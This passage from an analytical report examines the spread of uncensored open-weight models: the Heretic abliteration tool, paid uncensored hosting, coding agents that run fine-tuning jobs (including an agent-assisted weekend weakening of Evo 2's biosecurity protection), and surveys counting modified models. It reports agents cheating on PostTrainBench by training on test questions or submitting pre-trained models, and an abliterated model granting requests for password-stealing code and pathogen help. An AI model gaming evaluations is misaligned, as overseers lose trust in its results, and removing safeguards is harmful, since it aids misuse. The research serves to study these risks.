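The growth in the number of producers is harder to credit to Heretic. 10a Labs's own figures directly support less than half of the increase from 640 to 1,055 producers that it attributes to the tool. If Heretic's share of output was 54%, its users made roughly 820 models. At 4.6 models each, there were only about 180 such users, including any who had published before. More than half of the roughly 415 new accounts therefore seem to have used another method, or to have used Heretic without saying so. The count is also cumulative, so it could only go up, and at the earlier pace of about 29 new accounts a month, some 130 would have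 joined in those four and a half months anyway.

A small group of early users would also fit what Alice found on GitHub, where Weidmann publishes the program. According to WYSU, Heretic has become more popular there since February 2026, about three months after the jump in published models. The early users were probably people who already followed the subject, and a wider public arrived later.

Four and a half months is a short time to judge a new tool. Some of the early output must have come from a backlog of older models, since the 72 families that MuXodious worked through in 79 days can't all have been new, and a backlog eventually runs out. Weidmann's figures suggest that use continued. He told the Financial Times that by May 2026 people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic and downloaded them 13 million times. That is far more than the roughly 820 models that the survey implies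 for early March, but the two totals may have been counted differently. Adding compressed copies, at the survey's average of 2.4 per original, would raise the 820 to about 2,800.

The increase in uploads may overstate how much users' choice improved, because 10a Labs counted repositories without checking how many contained distinct models. If ten people run the same tool on the same popular model, the count of originals rises by ten, but someone looking for an uncensored copy gains little after the first. 10a Labs also did not test whether the new models refuse less or work better than older ones, and it used GPT-5 to classify the repositories without checking a sample by hand. Heretic very probably caused most of the increase in uploads, but its effect on the quality of uncensored models is unknown. That effect could be negative if people publish results that an experienced engineer would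 have thrown away.

### Weidmann's argument and its critics

Weidmann regards an AI model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. In his view, criminals' use of such systems is no more an objection to AI than to any other tool. He complains that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. He told NPR that if only the powerful have access to unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. He is therefore working to keep Heretic available even if platforms such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

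The argument about power has some force. A government can pay engineers to remove a model's safeguards, and a company that trains its own models can keep a version without any. Refusals therefore mainly restrict people who can do neither, and Heretic gives those people something powerful organisations could already get. Critics worry about this wider access because the people who gain most from an easy tool are those who could not have managed without it, including would-be criminals with no technical training as well as novelists and students.

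The comparison with a search engine is weaker, because a search engine may lead someone to a page about explosives but doesn't encourage them to build a bomb. Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that he finds encouragement more worrying than information. Some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful approval, and Hunter fears what that could do to a person with no other social contact. Weidmann could fairly answer that developers train models to sound friendly and that abliteration only removes the refusals, but those refusals had kept the models from responding to bomb plots in the same friendly way.

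Schwartz and Hunter accept that modified models have legitimate uses in security research and police work. They disagree with Weidmann mainly about whether those uses justify giving everybody an automatic tool. The evidence about harm is not yet good enough to settle this, because modified models run on private computers, where their developers cannot see what people ask. NPR therefore had to rely on scattered anecdotes.

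### Paying for access to a modified model

Someone who uses a hosted uncensored model doesn't need a computer that can run the model, the software to run it or the knowledge to choose the right file. The customer types into a web page or connects other software to the seller's computers, which run the model. This takes even less skill than level 4, using a finished model. Hosting matters most for models that are too large for a home computer, because a free download is of little use to someone who can't afford the hardware.

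General hosted services such as OpenRouter had almost no uncensored models in 2025, but specialised sellers offer more. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio. Most of its well-known text models come with their usual safeguards, but 10a Labs also lists several that Venice advertises as uncensored. One costs 20 cents per million word fragments of input (roughly the length of the Bible), and a version for role-play costs 50 cents. Another, a variant of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash, has "Heretic" in its name because someone made it with Weidmann's free tool.

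Venice also commissioned a model from Eric Hartford, whose Dolphin family began as a hobbyist project. Hartford made it by applying fine-tuning and abliteration to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Venice says the model refuses 2.2% of requests. The weights are public, and other accounts on Hugging Face have repackaged them 73 times. Because anyone with suitable hardware can run the same weights for free, Venice sells convenience as much as the model itself.

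Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the technique, does not release its altered weights. It runs the model on its own computers and sells access, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). At the end of August 2026, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the company's claim that the original's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". Labonne's abliterated model, by comparison, lost some of its ability.

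Customers have no good way to check such assurances. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI from CTC at West Point, points out that there are hundreds of public benchmarks for what models can do but almost nothing systematic on whether they are safe. Developers mostly measure safety privately, against their own standards, and sellers who advertise a low refusal rate measure it the same way.

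Abliteration's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, presents the service as a tool for professionals who test the security of computer systems, moderate online content, produce training data, study machine learning or work for defence contractors. Some of them plainly have a use for it. A moderation team that wants to train a filter for threats needs thousands of realistic threats, and most commercial models won't write them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a co-founder, Devon, wants defenders to move as fast as possible by imitating attackers. It adds that some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

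A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Weidmann objects to companies deciding what is acceptable, and this company does so too, though it forbids much less. Customers can add their own rules to allow, refuse, rewrite or redact requests, or refer them to a person. In examples on the company's home page, such rules block a request for help harassing a colleague and allow an authorised security team's request for attack code.

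These rules protect a business from misuse by its own staff or users, but they do little to protect the public from the customer, who writes the rules and can leave them out. According to SC Media, the company was working on ways to prevent violence but had no robust identity checks. By default, it also keeps no record of customers' requests or the model's answers. This appeals to a hospital or a security team with confidential data, but it would make misuse hard to investigate.

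TechCrunch soon tested the model and found that it granted requests for code to steal passwords from a web browser and for help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen, as Wright (2026) recounts in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*. Wright does not report whether the code worked or the biology was right, so the test is stronger evidence that the model did not refuse than that its answers were useful. Still, password theft is not one of the two subjects that the company rules out, and users did not have to prove that they were security testers.

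The critics have different concerns. Andrew Yoon, whom SC Media describes as an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicts a "grey market" of companies that sell the same models with their safeguards removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is alarmed that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and that American technology helps develop and run the models. McGuire's objection applies particularly to paid services. A government could impose duties on a hosted service, which has an owner, an address and paying customers, but could hardly impose them on everyone who has downloaded a file.

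In late September 2026, Anthropic added evidence about GLM-5.3, the model behind the service. Wright reports that the company's researchers removed the model's safeguards with abliteration and other techniques, and that the altered model then failed every test of whether it would refuse ethically dubious requests. Anthropic concluded that governments and other groups would probably use such models to cause real harm. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Wright's *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026) argues that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race at home as with safety. These are reasons to be careful with Anthropic's forecast, but not to doubt the test, because anyone with the public weights and enough computing power could repeat it.

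On October 23, 2026, Abliteration launched a cheaper model, an altered version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 that accepts images as well as text. The last four digits are probably a date, which would mean the company was selling an uncensored version six days after the original came out. Two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, were disclosed the same week. Abliteration advertised the model to "defenders who need access to the most cyber-capable models", and website owners rushing to find and repair weaknesses that week may well have wanted one, but anyone hoping to break into those sites could buy the same access.

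## 2026: AI coding agents that write and run fine-tuning jobs

Heretic carries out one procedure. If it fails on an unfamiliar model, or the user wants something it doesn't offer, the user needs an engineer's skills again. AI coding agents might supply those skills, because they can write the code for a training run, start the run and fix it when it breaks. Whether a beginner could get an uncensored model this way depends on how well agents train models, whether they refuse such work, and how much the user has to know to instruct them.

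### Assistants and agents

A coding assistant writes code on request, and the user copies it, runs it and pastes back any error message. Someone training a model with an assistant's help therefore still carries out most of the steps by hand.

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it operate a computer. As *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes, the program shows the model what has happened so far, and the model replies with an action, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for its next action. This can continue for hours without human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are well-known examples.

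| The engineer's task | What an assistant does | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | Suggests some | Picks one, and seldom changes it |
| Preparing data | Writes code to process the user's data | Finds, downloads and cleans data, but seldom checks that it is correct |
| Setting up software | Explains the steps | Installs what it needs on a machine that the user provides |
| Training or editing | Writes the script | Starts the run, follows it and adjusts the settings |
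| Diagnosing failures | Interprets errors that the user pastes in | Reads the errors, repairs the code and tries again |
| Testing | Writes a test | Runs tests repeatedly, and sometimes cheats on them |
| Packaging | Explains the formats | Saves a model that other software can load |

The largest difference is in diagnosis, because an agent can investigate a failure that nobody foresaw.

### Ten hours on one chip

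Rank and colleagues tested how well agents do ordinary post-training. They used four pre-trained models, each with up to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, the use of other software, creative writing and health advice. In each run, an agent had to raise one model's score on one test. It had internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. A separate language model checked for cheating, and if a run broke the rules, the researchers gave it the model's original score.

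The best agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the official versions trained by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. The untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models how to lay out an answer.

Agents did far better on some narrow tasks with a clear score. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to write correctly formed commands for other software 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google was training a model for general use, while the agent only had to improve on one test.

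A run by Claude Opus 4.5 shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of these agents. Its first training job ran for nearly six of the ten hours allowed before it timed out. The progress display showed an estimated total of almost 15 hours, so an experienced engineer would have stopped the job within minutes. The agent then cut the training data to about a tenth and finished a shorter job. When the trained model wouldn't load, the agent worked out that a file was missing and downloaded it. The model's score on the programming test rose from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and Rank and colleagues estimated the chip rental at up to about $30 a run.

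Scores have risen quickly since then. In the conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes, reports newer results from November. Its own system divides the work among several agents, which use a library of more than 300 research papers and change one part of the training process at a time.

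| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| Official versions of the models | 51.1% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, preparing data, training and evaluation as instructions and tools that an agent can use. According to *TrainExplorer*, this raised the average for one OpenAI model from 19.0% to 26.9%. Labonne's tutorial gave human readers similar help, including the small details that people used to learn from one another. *RSI-Prime* (2026) trains the models themselves for this kind of work, using records of past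 training experiments.

### Reliable work on an unsuitable plan

Average scores don't show why a run fails. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. It separated execution, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings, from strategy, meaning the choice of training algorithm, data source and stages.

Lim and colleagues concluded that agents execute reliably. Agents completed the whole process from data to finished model, repaired failures along the way and improved on the untrained models in all seven tests. But "reliably" is a little generous, because the researchers could confirm that training had started in only 900 of the 1,338 runs. Weaker models may account for many of the other 438. Several of the weaker models that Rank and colleagues tested scored no better than the untrained models.

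Agents were much worse at changing their plans. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training jobs (2.1%) involved a change of strategy. The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually adjusted all of a model's weights, while Codex CLI usually trained an adapter. Lim and colleagues added a second agent to review the results and give advice. The first agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. Having a person tell the agent once, partway through, to change strategy worked better, raising the score by up to 17.44 points compared with leaving the agent alone.

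This matters for removing safeguards because a technique that works on one model may need adjusting for another, as Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found. An agent that started with an unsuitable method would probably keep refining it until somebody intervened. That person would have to recognise that the method was failing, but would not need to know how to carry out a different one, since Lim and colleagues found that agents can implement an unfamiliar strategy when told to. Even this requirement may not last, as *TrainExplorer* changed strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code in the same study.

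### A team of agents matches an official model

In October 2026, *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance and three American universities, reported a much larger experiment. Four agents, all using Claude Opus 5.5, trained a small Qwen model for 104 hours. Each agent had a machine with eight graphics chips, and the experiment cost about $12,000. The agents had to produce a single model that was good at six kinds of task, using public data and without help from a stronger model.

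| | Untrained model | Agents' model | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests that the agents could use | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Tests that the agents did not know about | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The second row matters more because the agents could not have tailored their training to tests they didn't know existed. Their model's leads are small, and under the settings the agents used during the experiment, it scored 66.1 to the official model's 66.4. It is therefore safer to say that their model matched the official one than that it surpassed it. Even so, seven months earlier the best agent had averaged less than half the official models' score on PostTrainBench.

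Much of the difference came from better conditions. The experiment had 3,328 chip-hours of computing (four machines with eight chips each, running for 104 hours), compared with ten for a PostTrainBench run. Zhou and colleagues also supplied working starter code, including code for merging models, and a system that ran the jobs, saved the results and recovered from failures. A human operator restored lost machines but gave no research advice. The experiment shows that agents can choose data and methods well enough to match professionals, but it is weaker evidence that they can set everything up from scratch.

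The agents noticed when training examples had the wrong format, length or difficulty, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. All four also settled on the same main data source within the first hour and tried few alternatives.

### A safeguard weakened over a weekend

The agents in these studies were not asked to defeat a safeguard. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black of the research organisation GovAI, describes an experiment that did test this. It examined whether an agent could help someone without biology training weaken a protection in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic data. Evo 2's developers had left certain dangerous material out of its training data.

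Kamile Lukosiute, who had no previous experience in biology, did the work with Claude Code over one weekend in March 2026. Most of that time was spent waiting for the training to run, and the work cost about $760. Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for. Two earlier studies had shown that fine-tuning could weaken this protection. Righetti and colleagues judged that repeating the result added little danger, because other public models already outperform the altered one at the tasks that matter for misuse.

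They attach several caveats that limit what the case can show. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, so the experiment tested whether an agent can replace knowledge of biology, not of machine learning. Useful code had also come out since one of the earlier studies, in which an expert needed several weeks. Nobody attempted the same job without an agent, so it is unclear how much of the time saved was due to Claude Code and how much to the newer code.

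The altered model became clearly better at predicting its training data, but its improvement on similar data held back for testing was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). It may have memorised some of the training data without regaining much general ability. Righetti and colleagues still had the strong impression that agents make this work meaningfully easier, because Claude Code had done what they considered the hard parts.

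### From training models to removing refusals

Even if agents can train models, it takes several steps to conclude that they can help anyone remove a model's refusals, and some of those steps are better supported than others.

There is now very good evidence that agents can fine-tune small models. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, about half the most common size among the modified models Sokhansanj catalogued. But size is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because Lermen and colleagues used standard techniques to alter a 70-billion-parameter model on one chip in 2023.

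Removing refusals also looks like the same kind of work, and in some respects easier. The experiments of October 2023 used ordinary training software, and the agent would not need to teach the model new abilities. The compliance rate would also give it a single number to improve, as the test of software commands did. However, Rank and colleagues started with models that had only been through pre-training, and none of their seven tests measured refusals. Agents could plausibly remove refusals too, but these studies did not test whether they can.

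The quality of the resulting model is less certain. An agent that pursues a high compliance rate may damage the model's other abilities, and it can also cheat to raise the score. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained their models on the test questions. In preliminary runs with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, Lim and colleagues found either erratic results or training data contaminated with test material. A beginner might believe an excellent score that an expert might find suspicious.

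None of these studies included beginners, so the claim about beginners is the weakest part of the argument. The agents in PostTrainBench worked alone, but researchers had prepared the machine, written the instructions and supplied a program for scoring the model. In the Evo 2 experiment, an AI engineer rented the hardware, helped with the initial set-up and reviewed the agent's plan. If a beginner could do all that, a job that once required level 2 skills (carrying out a published method) would require little more than level 3 skills (running a prepared tool). Until someone tests this with beginners, the evidence that agents save engineers time is stronger than the evidence that they replace them.

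### What an agent adds to a free download

Anyone who wants an uncensored version of a popular model can usually download one openly from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which NPR notes "are not black markets". Some agents in PostTrainBench similarly downloaded a version that the model's developer had already trained and submitted it, instead of training the model they were given. The researchers rightly counted this as cheating, but a user who only wanted a working model might have been satisfied.

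An agent is more useful to people who can't find a finished model that meets their needs. Some might want to alter an obscure model that nobody else has altered, or a new one with an unusual design that Heretic can't handle. Others might want a model that seldom refuses and also knows a specialised subject, which takes further training. A company that moderates online content could use an agent to train such a model on its own confidential examples without needing an engineer, and a criminal group could do the same for a fraud in a particular language.

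An agent can also help with the simpler problems of level 4, such as choosing a compressed file that fits in the computer's memory or finding out why a program won't start. This help may reach more people than automated fine-tuning does, because far more people run models than train them.

Agents could also increase the supply of finished models. A producer who spends less time repairing failed runs can alter more models, and the people who download them benefit without using an agent themselves. Published counts can't yet confirm this because the 10a Labs survey ended in early March 2026, when the best agent on PostTrainBench only slightly outperformed an untrained model with a few examples in its prompt.

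### Whether providers can detect or refuse the work

Claude Code sends Anthropic the user's instructions and much of what the agent reads and writes, whereas running Heretic at home leaves no record with any company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company monitors for violations and may warn users, or limit or end their access. Providers of hosted agents therefore have an opportunity to intervene that developers of free tools lack.

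Seeing a fine-tuning job is easier than telling whether it is meant to remove safeguards, because the code is much the same whether the model is learning to summarise medical notes or to stop refusing requests. The training examples, tests and purpose differ, but even an openly stated purpose may not settle whether the job should be allowed. A rule that blocked every request to remove safeguards would also stop researchers who are testing defences, as Ma and colleagues did with Qwen.

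Anthropic's rules don't clearly cover the case either. The policy forbids users to bypass the guardrails of Anthropic's own products or "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A model file on someone's own computer is arguably neither a platform nor a service, and the standards that apply to all users don't mention altering other developers' open-weight models. They do forbid training a model on Claude's outputs without permission. That rule could apply if an agent wrote the training examples itself, but not if it used examples that someone else had published.

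Coding agents can refuse harmful work when their developers train them to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports a test with 61 malicious requests to Claude Code, such as writing malware or code to flood a website with traffic. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%. The requests concerned cyberattacks, so these figures don't measure how often Claude Code would refuse to remove another model's safeguards.

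Fable 5 also came with classifiers, separate programs that look for sensitive subjects in users' requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that requests flagged by the biology classifiers go to a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic introduced these classifiers after Lukosiute's weekend with Evo 2, so the lack of refusals in March may no longer be typical.

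Another set of classifiers covers work on frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which shows that Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user. Open-source developers and safety researchers protested, and the company apologised. It told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Flagged requests now go openly to Opus 4.8, according to an announcement reproduced by Willison.

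This safeguard would probably do little to stop anyone from removing refusals. Anthropic aims it at large projects, such as systems for pre-training or for spreading training across many machines, and says it should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on one chip is a much smaller job. A flagged user could still use Opus 4.8, which averaged 32.9% on PostTrainBench, well above the score of the best agent of March 2026.

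Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers of coding agents test privately whether their products help people alter biological models dangerously. They also suggest reserving some of these abilities for verified users, as OpenAI already does for cybersecurity. Anthropic runs similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A programme for researchers who study safeguards could reduce the harm from refusing everyone else, but a provider would still have to identify which requests to refuse.

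Such measures apply only to agents that a provider hosts. Claude Code can also work with other companies' models, and in *TrainExplorer*'s comparison it scored 31.7% with GLM-5.2, only 1.2 points less than with Opus 4.8. Abliteration sells GLM-5.2's successor, the open-weight GLM-5.3, with its refusals removed. Someone Anthropic turned away could use an agent built on that model, which would be much less likely to refuse.

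## How many modified models exist and what the counts measure

At least five counts of the modified models on Hugging Face cover the year from July 2025 to July 2026, with totals ranging from about 6,000 to more than 12,000. The latest figure, from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), is also one of the smallest.

| Count | Date of the data | What it includes | Method | Total |
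|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 1, 2025 | Text models without adequate safeguards, including some that never had any | Search, then inference from ancestry | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 9, 2025 | Text models whose name, tags or description match one of 18 keywords | Keyword search | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repositories linked to deliberate removal of safeguards | Search, then classification by GPT-5 | 12,360, of which 3,471 are originals |
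| NPR, carried by WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Not explained | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Not explained beyond the tags | Over 6,500 |

These figures are not a time series. In date order, they would suggest that half the modified models disappeared between March and May 2026. The two journalistic counts are also hard to reconcile, because Stokel-Walker's covers three labels but is barely larger than NPR's, which covers only one. The most likely explanation is that one count used Hugging Face's formal tags and the other matched words in names or descriptions, but neither article includes enough detail to check this.

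### Searching by keyword

Sokhansanj's software searched Hugging Face for each of the 18 keywords, removed duplicates and fetched the public information on every repository. It then discarded models that do something other than generate text, such as producing images or recognising speech. When a model's type was unclear, Sokhansanj kept the repository to avoid losing poorly labelled ones. None of these steps checked whether anyone had changed a model's safeguards.

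The keyword "abliterated" is close to proof that a model's safeguards were removed, but others on the list, such as "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", are much weaker evidence. A model trained to play characters in a story may refuse harmful requests as often as the model it was built from. The search also misses models that have lost their label, like the merges described earlier.

The 10a Labs survey gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a keyword search produces. Its search used a different, longer list of terms and returned 17,727 candidates, of which GPT-5 rejected 30.3%. If the same share of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were false alarms, about 6,000 would remain. The actual share could be higher or lower, since nobody has checked Sokhansanj's list.

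### Inferring safeguards from a model's ancestry

Lin and colleagues wanted to identify uncensored models even when their descriptions don't mention safeguards. A model inherits traits from the models it was built from and from its training data, and publishers often name these even if they explain little else. The page for one model in the collection didn't mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful answers. In a later test, that model answered 92.7% of harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase.

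The method has four steps.

1. Collecting candidates. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for 41 well-known model names. They added models from an online directory and from applications that advertise uncensored chat. This produced 17,104 models, whose pages named 1,309 datasets.
2. Drawing the family tree. Each model or dataset is a point, and an arrow runs from each parent to whatever someone made from it by training, merging, compression or another method.
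3. Labelling clear cases. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as safeguarded, and 171 datasets as either safe or unsafe.
4. Training a neural network on the labelled points and using it to label the rest.

The network combines what it knows about a model's neighbours in the tree. In simplified notation, it computes

h′ = α₁Wh₁ + α₂Wh₂ + …

where each h is a list of numbers that summarises one neighbour's page, W is a table of weights learned in training, and each α is the share of attention that the neighbour gets. The shares add up to 1. Suppose a single number could describe how uncensored something looks, from 0 to 1, and leave W out. A model with an uninformative page has two neighbours, a dataset of harmful answers that scores 0.9 and an ordinary parent model that scores 0.2. If the network gives the dataset 70% of its attention, the model scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3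 × 0.2 = 0.69, and counts as uncensored.

This method classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for a simple keyword match and 85.4% for Llama 3.3, a language model that read each page. The test was fairly easy, however, because the uncensored examples came from a directory of uncensored models or carried an "uncensored" tag, and the safeguarded ones came from official organisations that described their safety training. The 98.9% therefore measures how well the method reproduces what publishers openly state, and the method could be less accurate on obscure merges. In one of its known mistakes, the network labelled a small Llama model that Meta had trained for safety as uncensored because the model's page warned about unpredictable output.

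Ancestry also helped more with sorting the candidates than with finding them. The search for terms such as "uncensored" returned 15,732 models, equal to 92% of the final collection. A model with none of these terms on its page could be included only by another route, such as use by an application.

Missing records also limit the method. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a tag naming the model they came from, and only 7.1% had one naming their training data. Lin and colleagues recovered some of the missing links from free text and configuration files. Uncensored models seem to be better documented than most, since 10a Labs traced the origin of all but 6.3% of its repositories. People who advertise an abliterated model have good reason to name the original. But a survey that relies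 on labels will mostly find models that their makers wanted to publicise.

### Sorting candidates with a language model

10a Labs searched for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and also collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. GPT-5 then put each candidate in one of five categories: original uncensored model, compressed copy, merge, harmful dataset or false alarm. The headline total of 12,360 is the sum of the first four, so it includes 178 datasets as well as models.

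GPT-5 classified the candidate repositories in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not measure its accuracy. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.3 scored 85.4% on a similar task. GPT-5 is a stronger model and probably did better. Even if it misclassified only 5% of the candidates, that would be about 890 repositories, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the totals.

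Collecting everything from 15 chosen producers would exaggerate how much of the supply comes from a few prolific accounts, because the survey would include those producers' unlabelled models but miss other people's.

### How definitions drive the totals

Compressed copies are the main reason the totals exceed the number of what most people would call modified models. They make up about three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' list and two-thirds of the 10a Labs repositories. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls from 11,598 to about 2,950, and the 10a Labs total falls to 4,018 if merges count as separate models or 3,471 if they don't. Sokhansanj did not separate copies from originals, but at least 4,609 of the 8,608 repositories contained GGUF files, the usual format for compressed copies, so at most 4,000 did not. Excluding copies therefore reduces the range of the three totals from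 8,600–12,400 to roughly 3,000–4,000.

The studies agree partly by coincidence, because they also define "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs counts a model as an original only if someone deliberately changed its safety behaviour. Its survey begins in January 2024, so it leaves out Hartford's first models. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, so their count includes GPT-J and the basic version of Mistral 7B, a popular French model, neither of which had safeguards to remove.

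The broad definition suits a study of cybercrime, because a criminal doesn't care whether a model lost its safeguards or never had any. It is less suitable for measuring how many people remove safeguards, and it also distorts the start of the timeline. According to Lin and colleagues, the first 36 uncensored models appeared on March 2, 2022, but one of them, GPT-J, came out in 2021. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* explains that Hugging Face gives all its early uploads the same creation date, so the 36 models almost certainly did not arrive together.

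By any of these definitions, modified models are a tiny part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site on February 28, 2026. The 12,182 models in the 10a Labs survey, collected about a week later, are less than half of one percent of that total. This percentage understates how common they are among chatbots, because the total also includes models for images, speech and many other purposes.

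### The slowdown of 2025 and the later rise

Sokhansanj found that the number of modified models grew fastest in the second half of 2024 and that growth appeared to have slowed by the end of August 2025. Sokhansanj's proposed explanation was that developers were introducing fewer notable models for people to alter, probably because rising training costs had driven some developers out.

The slowdown ended when the output of new originals rose sharply after Heretic appeared. But total uploads, including copies, may have changed much less. 10a Labs estimates that they peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new uncensored models in March 2025, up from 42 in April 2023. They used a broader definition, which inflates their 2025 figure, so it can't be compared closely with the 10a Labs estimate. Still, part of the later growth in uploads may have been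 a recovery from the dip that Sokhansanj noticed.

All such timelines leave out models that were deleted before the data was collected, so they undercount earlier months and make growth look steeper than it was. A researcher who repeated the 10a Labs survey today, for example, would not find the copies on Triangle104's account. If NPR's figure of about 600 abliterated models in 2024 came from looking up creation dates in 2026, it has the same weakness.

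### What downloads measure

The 8,608 repositories of uncensored models in Sokhansanj's collection had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. That is about as many as one popular model with its safeguards intact, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen 2.5, which had 38.4 million.

Neither number counts distinct users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads since 2020, used internal records that count at most one download per user per model per day. Sokhansanj had only the public totals, which are less precise. The internal records still include some automatic traffic. The study gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests keep downloading a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. The study treats downloads as a sign of relative attention and reuse, not as a measure of use.

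Automatic traffic probably favours the Qwen model in Sokhansanj's comparison, because more companies build ordinary models into their software. The figures also leave out Ollama's library. Uncensored models' share of actual use could therefore be larger than the comparison suggests, but no published figure measures the difference.

Lin and colleagues' download figures need even more care. They report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's. Most of the difference comes from a few models at the top of the list. The basic Mistral 7B had 20 million downloads, and five models that had only been pre-trained had a combined 50 million, or 28% of the total. None of the ten most downloaded models has "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name. Fewer than 8% of the models passed 10,000 downloads, so the typical model had far fewer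 than the average.

Downloads are also concentrated on a few accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, the 20 most downloaded accounts had 85.8% of the total. The other 1,283 accounts had about 6 million downloads, spread over nearly 4,000 repositories. Downloads are normally concentrated on Hugging Face. When *Economies of Open Intelligence* excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, it removed more than half the models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. Many of the repositories in the counts of uncensored models probably have very few users.

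### Whether labelled models comply

A label such as "uncensored" is a publisher's description, and the publisher may be wrong or exaggerating. Two of the studies tested samples.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 20 modified, 5 unmodified | 84 uncensored, 22 safeguarded |
| Prompts | 50 | 55 |
| What counts as compliance | GPT-5 judges that the model complied, fully or partly | The response contains none of 227 stock refusal phrases |
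| Modified or uncensored models | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Unmodified or safeguarded models | 19.2% | 23.1% |

Both gaps are far too wide to be due to chance. Sokhansanj's results varied from model to model by about 12 percentage points in each group. If the models were random samples, the 61-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points, but Sokhansanj picked them by a rule that favoured large and recent models in each family. The smallest one tested had about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the collection was 8.1 billion. Compliance did not depend on size among the models tested, so smaller ones may well behave the same way.

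The choice of models also affects how far the result applies to the total of 8,608. Eighteen of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, and none has "roleplay". The 80.0% is therefore good evidence that explicitly labelled models seldom refuse, but it does not show this for models found through weaker keywords.

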